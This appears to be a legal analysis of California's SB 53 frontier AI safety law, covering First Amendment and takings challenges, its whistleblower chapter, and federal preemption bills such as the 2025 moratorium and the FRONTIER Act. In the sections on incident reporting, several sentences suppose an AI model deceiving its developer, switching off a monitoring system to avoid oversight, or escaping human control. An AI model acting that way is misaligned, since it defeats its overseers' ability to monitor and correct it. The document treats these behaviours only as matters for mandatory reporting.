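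On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling as of November 28, according to Popular AI (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), and there is no sign of one since. A broad ruling that strict scrutiny applies to AI disclosures would immediately endanger SB 53's transparency chapter. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would matter less, because SB 53 is written differently from the law xAI is challenging.

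xAI's own filing could help California defend SB 53. The company complained that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers." It also argued that test results are more useful to customers than information about data, and cited the model cards (documents describing a model's performance and behavior) that it publishes for its own models. SB 53 asks large developers for information about risks, and it lets them provide that information in a model card.

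### SB 53's disclosure duties, from least to most exposed

A court would examine each duty in the transparency chapter separately, and some resemble the duties in the earlier cases much more than others do.

| Duty | Closest comparison | Risk under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one's own safety framework | Ordinary safety regulation | Low |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Emissions from a company's own operations | Low |
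| Avoid misleading statements | False advertising law | Low for statements about products, higher for public debate |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | Workplace accident reports | Low to moderate |
| Publish a safety framework | Content-moderation reports in *X Corp.* | Moderate |
| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk | Confidential assessments in *NetChoice* | Moderate to high |
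| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Climate risk reports | High |

The duty to follow a framework mainly regulates conduct. If a company's framework commits it to testing, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons, SB 53 requires it to run the test. The company decides what to promise. A developer could still object that the state forced it to publish the commitment and then punished it for breaking it, but that objection is to the duty to publish.

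The ban on misleading statements restricts speech rather than compelling it. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the state can punish a developer that invents safety results to sell a model. But SB 53 also covers statements outside advertising, such as a chief executive's essay about whether the company's models could escape human control. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to hold that all false statements are unprotected. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps the state defend the ban, and a judge could also limit the ban to commercial speech.

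Incident reports mostly concern facts, because they cover events that have already happened. The difficult case is a model that deceives its developer, because the developer must judge whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." Still, a company can report that its model switched off a monitoring system without expressing a view on AI policy.

A safety framework falls between a factual description and an opinion. A company can describe its tests, security measures and chain of command without taking a political position. Requiring it to explain how it defines dangerous capability thresholds is closer to the requirement in *X Corp.*, because reasonable people disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous. California could reply that each company only has to describe the thresholds it uses. The state made a similar argument about content moderation and lost, although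 defining hate speech is much more political than determining whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

The public risk summaries are the most vulnerable to this argument because they address disasters that have not happened. A developer would compare them with the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected, which required companies to make predictions on a politically contested subject. The comparison has force, but SB 53 requires a developer to summarize assessments it has carried out under its own framework, and many of these will be records of what a model did in a test. The assessments also concern the company's own product, whereas climate change is a worldwide problem that no single company causes. A judge could accept the test results as commercial facts and still object to a required forecast of how likely a catastrophe is.

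Cal OES keeps the internal-use summaries from the public, which makes them less burdensome but harder to defend as commercial speech, because they cannot help customers choose a product. California would need to defend them as ordinary regulatory filings. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a requirement that investment managers file confidential reports of their holdings with securities regulators. Those reports listed facts, however, and summaries of catastrophic risk contain more judgment.

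### What California would need to prove

Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. California would find it harder to show that it could not achieve that aim while compelling less speech. A challenger would point to the alternatives from the climate ruling, voluntary disclosure and direct regulation.

California tried relying on voluntary disclosure before SB 53. The Legislature found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks but that some did not report consistently or in enough detail. That finding would help the state, but the climate ruling suggests that judges also want evidence in the court record. For that evidence, the state might compare what developers published before and after January 2026, or show that officials acted on an incident report.

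Direct regulation, which would resemble the SB 1047 bill that Newsom vetoed, would be a strange alternative for a developer to recommend. If courts rejected SB 53's disclosure duties, California could impose the mandatory safety standards that Newsom's administration now recommends, and those would restrict developers more than publishing a document does.

### Trade secrets and the right to redact

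A developer could also bring xAI's property claim against SB 53. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The Court held that disclosing safety data a pesticide maker had given federal regulators could be a taking if the government had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the company had submitted it knowing that the government might release it.

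SB 53 avoids most of this problem because developers may redact trade secrets from anything they publish. LawAI describes the redaction right as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such claims. AB 2013 has no similar provision, and xAI complained that it could not mark any of its information as confidential. Under SB 53, a developer could omit the details of a valuable testing method but still report that it tested the model and what it found.

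The right to redact does not cover reports sent to Cal OES, but those reports are exempt from public records requests, so a company does not lose a secret merely by filing one. The state can share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor and other agencies, and a leak could destroy a secret's value. If that happened, the company would normally have to sue for compensation. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that courts generally have no reason to block a government action as a taking when the owner can seek payment afterward. The property claim is therefore unlikely to block SB 53, even if a developer wins damages over a particular disclosure.

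### Why the ban on retaliation survives

The speech argument is much weaker against the whistleblower chapter, which mostly regulates what an employer does. A state can forbid a company to fire an engineer, cut the engineer's pay or enforce a gag clause without making the company express any view. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities whose law schools denied military recruiters equal access. The law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court reasoned that the law regulated their conduct and left them free to criticize the policy.

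SB 53 similarly leaves a developer free to disagree with its employee. If an engineer warns the Attorney General that a model is dangerous, the company can reply that the engineer is wrong, but it can't punish the engineer for a protected report or rely on a contract that forbids one. The chapter therefore allows more people to speak, unlike the laws in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, which made unwilling companies speak.

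Although a gag contract consists of words that two parties agreed on, states have long refused to enforce contracts that conflict with public policy, including promises to conceal a crime. Under SB 53, a confidentiality agreement can still protect trade secrets from competitors, the press and the public, as long as it lets insiders report to the people and authorities the statute lists.

A developer could argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of staff. In *Slattery v. Hochul* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers New York let an anti-abortion pregnancy center pursue such a claim against a state ban on punishing employees for their reproductive health decisions. The center existed to promote a message and said that employees who rejected the message would undermine it. An AI company that sells models to the public would find it very hard to show that a safety engineer's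 private warning to the state interferes with its expression in the same way.

The internal reporting process raises a small compelled speech issue, because a large developer must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. These updates are private and describe the company's own investigation. The company may write that it found no danger, so the duty does not force it to endorse the employee's concern.

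### The required workplace notice

The duty to tell covered employees about their rights is the part of the whistleblower chapter most open to a speech challenge. A developer can comply by displaying a notice in its workplaces and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure the employee acknowledges it. Either way, the company has to deliver information it might prefer not to share.

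Rulings on labor-rights posters are the closest comparison, and they reached different results. In *Lake Butler Apparel v. Secretary of Labor* (1975), a federal appeals court in the South upheld a requirement to display a workplace safety poster. The court gave little weight to the employer's First Amendment objection because the employer remained free to criticize the law. But in *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a federal rule that would have required millions of employers to post a notice about employees' rights to join unions and bargain collectively.

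The 2013 decision is less useful to an AI developer than it first appears. The court relied on a section of federal labor law that protects employers' speech about unions, although it used First Amendment cases to interpret that section. SB 53 has no similar section. Employers and unions also campaign against each other over whether workers should organize, so a notice about union rights can seem to favor one side. In 2014 the full D.C. court overruled its earlier decisions, including this one, to the extent they limited *Zauderer* to preventing deception.

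California could also rely on *FAIR*. The law schools in that case had to send emails and post notices telling students where to meet recruiters, and the Supreme Court considered these factual messages incidental to a rule about conduct. SB 53's notice likewise supports a rule about how employers treat their staff. The notice is factual because it explains rights under state law. It also concerns the company's own workplace, unlike the notice about state services in *NIFLA*.

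A developer could respond that the notice is not commercial speech and that California could publicize the rights itself. The state could run advertisements, but it has no list of covered employees, and the definition is unclear enough that some of them may not know the law covers them. A notice from the employer reaches them at little cost. SB 53 also lets the company choose its own wording and add its own opinion, although a notice that discouraged employees from contacting the Attorney General could be evidence of an illegal policy.

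The notice is therefore likely to survive. If a court struck it down, the ban on retaliation would still protect covered employees, but those who had never heard of SB 53 would be less likely to use that protection.

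## Bills in Congress that would only bar state AI laws

Congress can displace SB 53 more surely than a lawsuit can, even if the law burdens neither commerce nor speech. The bluntest option is a bare moratorium, which forbids states to enforce AI laws for a set number of years without supplying a federal rule in their place. The House passed one in May 2025, and the Senate removed it almost six weeks later. SB 53 was still a bill then, but the wording of these proposals shows how a similar ban would affect each of the law's chapters.

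### The ten-year ban in the House

Republicans put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures that the U.S. House of Representatives passed 215 to 214. The ban would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Congress often preempts state law by forbidding states to enforce it, and it worded the Airline Deregulation Act in much the same way, although the title *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) implies that the ban's wording was defective.

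The bill had two exceptions. One covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The other set three conditions for a state law to survive:

- Its primary purpose and effect must be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures in a way that helps people adopt it.
- It must not impose substantive requirements on AI, unless federal law imposes them or a generally applicable law imposes them equally on comparable systems that do not use AI.
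- Any fee or bond must be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

The bill joined these conditions with "and," so a law had to meet all of them. Read literally, the bill protected almost no generally applicable laws, because the main purpose of a law against fraud or negligence is not to promote AI. A court could avoid that result by holding that such a law does not "regulate" AI models.

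### The Senate's funding condition

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thought a freestanding ban on state laws would probably fail that test. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which Trump later used in his executive order.

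Cruz's June draft renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million to the program. Supporters called the pause voluntary and said it applied only to states that took the new money, but Tech Policy Press argued that the drafters could easily have written that limit into the text and had not. According to a critical analysis released through the Senate Commerce Committee, the draft would freeze the entire $42.45 billion program until states certified that they were complying. Its example was Utah, which had been allotted $317 million and already had an AI law.

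Cruz's committee then revised the text so that only states that accepted some of the new $500 million would risk losing their broadband grants, as LawAI's *The AI moratorium* explained. That made the choice more voluntary, but a state that accepted a small share of the new money could still lose its much larger existing grant.

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a shorter pause with more exceptions. Their Senate text would have bound participating states for five years. According to Broadband Breakfast, those states could still have enforced laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

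| Version | Length | States bound | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | Ten years | All | Criminal penalties, and laws that mainly promote AI |
| Revised Senate text, June 2025 | Ten years | Those that took new broadband money | Laws not specific to technology, according to Cruz |
| Blackburn and Cruz, late June 2025 | Five years | Those that took new broadband money | Child safety, names and likenesses, if the burden on AI was not undue |

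### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On the evening of June 30, she, Republican Susan Collins, and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed removing the moratorium entirely, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate agreed shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Trump signed the package without it on July 4.

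Supporters of the ban argued against a patchwork of state laws, as the administration later did. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the federal government should therefore set the rules. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 proposed. A moratorium would also have given Congress time to write a national standard.

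Opponents replied that Congress might never write federal rules to replace the state laws. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress to reject the House ban, partly because it offered no federal protections in place of the state ones. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also asked Congress to remove the ban, although they supported the rest of the package. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

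The 99-1 vote exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after his deal collapsed. Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and privacy, which left room for preemption later. Cantwell also said she hoped to work on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The senators mainly objected to removing state rules without replacing them.

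### What the ban would have done to SB 53's disclosure duties

The House version would almost certainly have stopped California from enforcing the transparency chapter. The bill listed "documentation" among the requirements that a protected state law could not impose on AI models, so its drafters evidently considered paperwork a form of regulation. That weakens an argument the state could make, that the chapter regulates companies rather than models. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell expected the ban to block AB 2013, California's law on training data disclosure. She opposed the moratorium and had a reason to read it broadly, but the bill's text supports her on this point.

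The exceptions would not have protected SB 53. The law enforces its disclosure duties with civil rather than criminal penalties. The duties apply only to developers of very large AI models, so they are not generally applicable, and their main purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI. The later exceptions, for children and likenesses, do not concern catastrophic risk.

The phrase "entered into interstate commerce" might have left one duty in force, that of sending internal-use summaries to Cal OES. California could argue that a model no customer has used has not entered commerce. A developer would reply that its staff use the model in several states, or that it trained the model in a data center outside California. That reply is plausible, so California could not rely on its argument.

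All the versions barred enforcement without repealing any law. Cantwell noted that states could still have passed new AI laws, though they would have had little reason to. SB 53 would have remained law, but a developer could have ignored its disclosure duties until the ban expired. It is less clear whether California could then have sued over violations committed during the ban. State law generally pauses the deadline for a lawsuit while a statute forbids the suit, which would help California. A developer would answer that Congress had given it a right to operate free of those duties, and that penalizing it afterward would defeat that right.

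### Whether a ban on regulating models protects an employer

The whistleblower chapter would have had a better chance of surviving, because a ban on firing an engineer who contacts the Attorney General does not regulate an AI model in the ordinary sense of "regulate". A developer can comply with the chapter without changing a model, testing it or publishing anything about it.

Airline cases support this reading. The Airline Deregulation Act uses the phrase "related to," which is much broader than "regulating." Yet in *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017), the full Eighth Circuit held that the act did not block a lawsuit by a flight paramedic who said his employer had fired him for reporting safety violations. The court overruled its 2002 decision rejecting a flight attendant's whistleblower claim. If safety complaints are too remote from an airline's services, they should also be too remote from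 the regulation of an AI company's models.

A developer's best response is that the chapter exists to control AI models. It covers only frontier developers, protects reports about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to run an internal reporting process that becomes part of how they manage that risk. A judge might accept this argument for the internal process, but it is weaker for the ban on retaliation, because a law's purpose does not change what it regulates. But California could not rely heavily on the presumption against preemption, because the Supreme Court said in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debt that it does not apply the presumption when Congress has written an express preemption clause.

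The exception for generally applicable laws would not exempt SB 53's whistleblower chapter if a court decided that the chapter regulates models. Axios (2025) reported Cruz's view that laws not specific to technology, such as consumer protection laws, would be unaffected. But SB 53 protects only people who work for frontier developers. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry, fits Cruz's description much better.

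Employees could also argue that the ban would not stop their lawsuits, because the House bill said that no "State or political subdivision" could enforce a covered law, and an employee who sues for retaliation is neither. However, Cantwell assumed that the ban would block private lawsuits by people shown in sexual deepfakes. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), a case about changes to a frequent flyer program, the Supreme Court also read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act to block some private claims. An employee would therefore do better to argue that the whistleblower chapter does not regulate models.

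If the House version had become law and an engineer had told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking its published safety framework, the state could not have fined the developer, so the report might have accomplished little. If the developer had fired the engineer, the engineer could probably still have sued, because SB 53 protects a report of a violation whether or not the state can punish it.

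### The objection that Congress cannot command the states

California could also have challenged the House ban itself under *Murphy v. NCAA*. In that 2018 case, the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Sports leagues had sued to stop New Jersey from lifting its own ban on betting at casinos and racetracks. The Court held that the Constitution lets Congress regulate people and businesses but not order state legislatures to keep or pass laws.

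The leagues had defended the statute as preemption. Justice Samuel Alito answered that a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, and must be "best read as one that regulates private actors." The betting statute failed because it restricted only states and gave private parties no rights.

The House moratorium looks similar at first. It was directed at states, imposed no duties on AI companies and mentioned no rights for them. A challenger could argue that Congress had left a subject unregulated and then ordered states to do the same.

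Supporters have a good reply in *Murphy* itself. Alito discussed the Airline Deregulation Act, which is also addressed to states, and explained that in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. A court could read the moratorium as giving developers a right to build and sell AI free of state rules. The power to regulate commerce would support such a right, and developers would still have to obey general federal laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices. Congress also did something similar in 1998, when it temporarily barred states from taxing internet access without creating a federal tax in its place. It extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

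The *Murphy* objection would therefore probably fail for the transparency chapter. The objection is stronger where no private party's freedom is at stake. Cantwell thought that the House ban would stop states from enforcing rules on how state agencies buy and use commercial AI, and a federal law that controls how a state runs its own agencies comes much closer to a command. The reasoning of *Murphy* also helps employees indirectly. If the moratorium is valid because it gives companies a right, a judge must decide what that right includes. The judge could easily find a right to develop AI without state interference in the text, but would have difficulty finding a right to punish employees for talking to the authorities.

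### How a funding condition differs

Unlike preemption, a funding condition applies only if the state takes the money, so the *Murphy* objection largely does not apply. Under an ordinary condition, California could refuse the grant and keep enforcing SB 53. If it took the grant and broke the terms, it would usually lose the money, but SB 53 would remain in force.

The Senate text mixed the two approaches, with a flat prohibition that would have applied once a state took the new funds. LawAI concluded that private parties could probably have enforced it. If California had accepted even a small grant, a developer that the state tried to fine under SB 53 could have asked a judge to dismiss the case, even if the federal government had not withheld any money.

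Congress's power to attach conditions to federal grants has limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but it said conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not threaten all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand the program. California's broadband allocation of about $1.9 billion is less than 1 percent of a year's state budget, so losing it would hurt far less than losing Medicaid money. California's stronger arguments would be that an AI rule has little to do with laying internet cables and that Congress cannot attach a surprising new condition to money it has already promised.

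### Attempts to use the defense bill

Republicans tried again in the fall of 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered attaching it to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard in that bill or in a separate one.

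The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, but the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass a rider without Democratic votes. Democrats opposed the idea, as did some Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis. Thirty-six attorneys general also wrote to Congress against it. In early December, Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that its supporters would look elsewhere. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws about a week later.

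A year later, the defense bill again carried unrelated legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a version dated December 8, includes divisions on water projects and forests. There is no sign that negotiators have added a ban on state AI laws to it or to the year-end spending bills. A rider on a spending bill would probably be a funding condition, and it would usually last only for that fiscal year unless Congress renewed it.

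The prospects for a bare moratorium have worsened since the first attempt. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) found that no AI bill had enough support to pass and that Cantwell still opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. After the midterm elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) noted that Democrats are due to control both chambers from January. Supporters of preemption have turned to bills, such as the Great American AI Act, that offer federal rules in exchange and so meet the objection that defeated the moratorium in 2025.

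## Bills in Congress that would put federal rules in place of state ones

Bills that combine preemption with federal rules for developers largely avoid the *Murphy* objection to the 2025 moratorium, because they impose duties on AI companies and so regulate private parties. How much of SB 53 would survive depends on each bill's wording, but the transparency chapter is far more likely to be preempted than the whistleblower chapter.

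### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the legislative recommendations Trump had ordered in December. It is a short list of principles, not a bill. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also wanted to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models illegally.

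States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control over where companies build data centers and how state agencies use AI.

A statute based on these principles would almost certainly displace the transparency chapter, which regulates how companies manage risk while developing models. It is less clear whether it would displace the whistleblower chapter, which neither regulates development in the ordinary sense nor is generally applicable. The 2025 moratorium raised the same difficulty.

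The White House offered little to replace SB 53's disclosure duties. It did not propose mandatory incident reports, and it opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. It recommended that national security agencies gain enough expertise to understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers.

### What the Great American AI Act would require

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is formally introduced. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and also covers subjects such as education and the labor market. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favored stricter oversight of AI, according to LawAI's Bullock in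 *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

The draft's safety rules closely follow SB 53. They use the same revenue threshold for large developers, require similar safety frameworks and model reports, and set the same deadlines for reporting incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

Incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could choose to receive them too. A developer that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to order compliance.

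The draft defines an incident differently from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition doesn't require actual harm but leaves out models that deceive their developers. A company would therefore have to report a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, which SB 53's transparency chapter does not require. But if a model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, the company might have no federal duty to report it.

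Unlike SB 53, the draft would also require outside audits. CAISI would license independent verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire one to check every six months whether their frameworks were good enough and whether they were following them.

Bullock thinks the power to write regulations would matter as much as the audits. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, whereas California has to accept a document that addresses the required topics in vague terms, as xAI's published framework does in his view. The benefit would depend on whether the administration wanted to use the power, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

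### Which state laws the draft would displace

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Its saving clauses would preserve generally applicable laws, common law remedies such as product liability claims, and laws on activities after deployment.

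Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, turning them into national standards that state attorneys general could help enforce. The office expected the draft to preempt AB 2013, California's training data law, and part of SB 942, a California law on labeling AI-generated content. It also expected the draft to preserve generally applicable laws, including "labor and workplace protections."

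This explanation does not make clear whether the whistleblower chapter would survive. Trahan's staff included whistleblower protection among the standards they wanted to make federal, which suggests that California's version would be preempted. But the chapter is also a workplace protection, though only for a single industry.

The draft's wording favors employees. A law against firing an engineer for contacting the Attorney General governs how a developer treats its staff, not what it does with a model, so it does not specifically regulate development. A developer could cite a congressional office's answers to questions as evidence that the sponsors aim to replace state whistleblower standards, but courts give much more weight to a statute's text.

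The developer might also argue that the chapter regulates development in practice. Bullock expects judges to consider a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that federal law on slaughterhouses overrode a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court reasoned that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. SB 53's ban on retaliation does not command developers in the same way, because a company can obey it without changing how it trains or tests models.

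Even parts of the transparency chapter might survive preemption. California could argue that an incident involving a model already on the market happens after deployment, so a duty to report it does not regulate development. The same argument might preserve the requirement for some internal-use summaries, because Trahan's office describes use inside a company as a form of deployment. The sponsors clearly expected federal reports to replace the state ones, but they did not write that into the preemption clause.

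### How the draft's employee protections compare with SB 53

| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency chapter | A violation of federal AI law |
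| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to act | Not specified in the sponsors' summary |
| Remedies | Court orders and attorney's fees, and probably damages under other parts of the Labor Code | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, litigation costs and attorney's fees |
| Burden of proof | The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then justify its action by clear and convincing evidence | Not specified in the sponsors' summary |
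| Anonymity | Large developers must run an anonymous internal process | No required internal process |

The draft would protect more people than SB 53 does, but for fewer kinds of reports. For example, an engineer on a lab's biosecurity team might conclude that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, even though the lab has followed every federal rule. SB 53 would protect the engineer from retaliation for warning California's Attorney General, but the draft would not, because the engineer has no violation to report.

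Bullock calls this a serious defect. He adds that the federal protection would be largely redundant in California, where state law already protects employees who report violations. That underrates the draft's value to contractors, whom SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower statute mostly leave out. Double back pay would also be a clearer remedy than anything in SB 53. But a covered employee who lost SB 53's protection and got only the draft's would be worse off when reporting a danger that breaks no law, which is the main situation SB 53's whistleblower chapter was meant to address.

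### The narrower FRONTIER Act

The draft's sponsors turned its safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on July 23, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They left out the whistleblower section. There is no sign that anyone formally introduced the whole draft.

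The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Incidents would include any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, and deception by a model, which the June draft omitted. The largest developers would need ongoing outside assessments, and the Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

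The size test would also change. A developer would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover a heavily funded startup that earns too little to count as a large developer in California.

The preemption clause covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports to government. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no date on which states would regain their powers.

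| SB 53 provision | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and model reports | Displaced for three years | Displaced indefinitely |
| Incident reports to Cal OES | Displaced for three years, but arguable for models already released | Displaced indefinitely |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Probably displaced for three years | Displaced indefinitely |
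| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear | Probably displaced in part |
| Ban on gagging and retaliation | Probably survives | Very likely survives |
| Anonymous internal reporting process | Probably survives | Mostly survives |

California's best argument for keeping the transparency chapter would be that Congress used the word "new" to block additions to state law while preserving duties already in force when the bill became law. A developer would answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that a ban on enforcing state rules makes little sense if the existing ones remain. A court would probably adopt the developer's reading because it fits the sponsors' promise of a uniform national standard. Congress could easily prevent the dispute by naming the state laws it wanted to displace.

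The FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly false statements only in the reports that developers publish about their models. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers other statements about catastrophic risk, such as a claim in a press interview. If the federal bill displaced SB 53's ban, California would have to rely on its general laws against deceptive business practices, which the bill preserves.

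### A gap before the federal rules start

The FRONTIER Act does not delay preemption, so states could lose their powers on the day it became law. Developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For up to six months, a developer might have nowhere to file a federal report and no enforceable duty to file one with Cal OES. If the incident posed an imminent risk to life, the developer would still have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

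Under the bill, California's Attorney General could opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to the federal government. Cal OES, which receives them now, could not opt in itself. The opt-in would depend on regulations that the Commerce Department "may" issue. An administration that opposed state involvement could delay those regulations, and California would then have to argue in court that it could opt in without them.

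After opting in, the state could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules and seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But it could not start a case over violations that the U.S. Attorney General was already suing over. If the Attorney General sued after the state did, a court would have to pause the state's case on the overlapping violations, so a weak federal lawsuit could delay a stronger one by California.

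The federal disclosure duties could also face a First Amendment challenge, since the amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If a court struck down the duty to publish risk assessments as compelled speech, the preemption clause might still prevent California from enforcing any version of its own. The bill has no provision returning power to the states in that case.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to employees

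The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would affect SB 53's whistleblower chapter much less. The clause covers disclosure and reporting "by a developer," and an engineer who contacts the Attorney General against the company's wishes is not speaking for the developer. Banning retaliation against that engineer also does not require the company to disclose anything.

It is less clear whether the bill would preempt the monthly updates that large developers must send to employees who use the internal reporting process. The bill defines disclosure to include information that a developer gives to any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that this covers an update on its investigation. Preempting the updates would weaken the internal process but would not affect an employee's right to sue over retaliation.

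SB 53 could even support the federal system proposed in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident to the Commerce Department confidentially, but it would not protect an employee whose company found out. SB 53 already protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, so a covered engineer in California could report to the department and rely on state law if the company retaliated. An engineer in a state without similar protection would take a greater risk.

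SB 53's protection for employees who report violations of its transparency chapter would become less useful, because a developer could argue that it cannot violate duties that Congress has displaced. SB 53 also protects reports of danger, and that protection does not depend on those duties. California's general whistleblower statute would also protect an employee who reported a violation of the FRONTIER Act itself, because it covers federal as well as state law.

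### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add federal protection for employees without creating disclosure rules for companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote the bill, and Obernolte introduced the House version in May 2025. Obernolte also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which has no employee protections.

The act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to LegisTrack's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). These workers could take their concerns to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement or Congress. Including Congress would remove the doubt under SB 53 about whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

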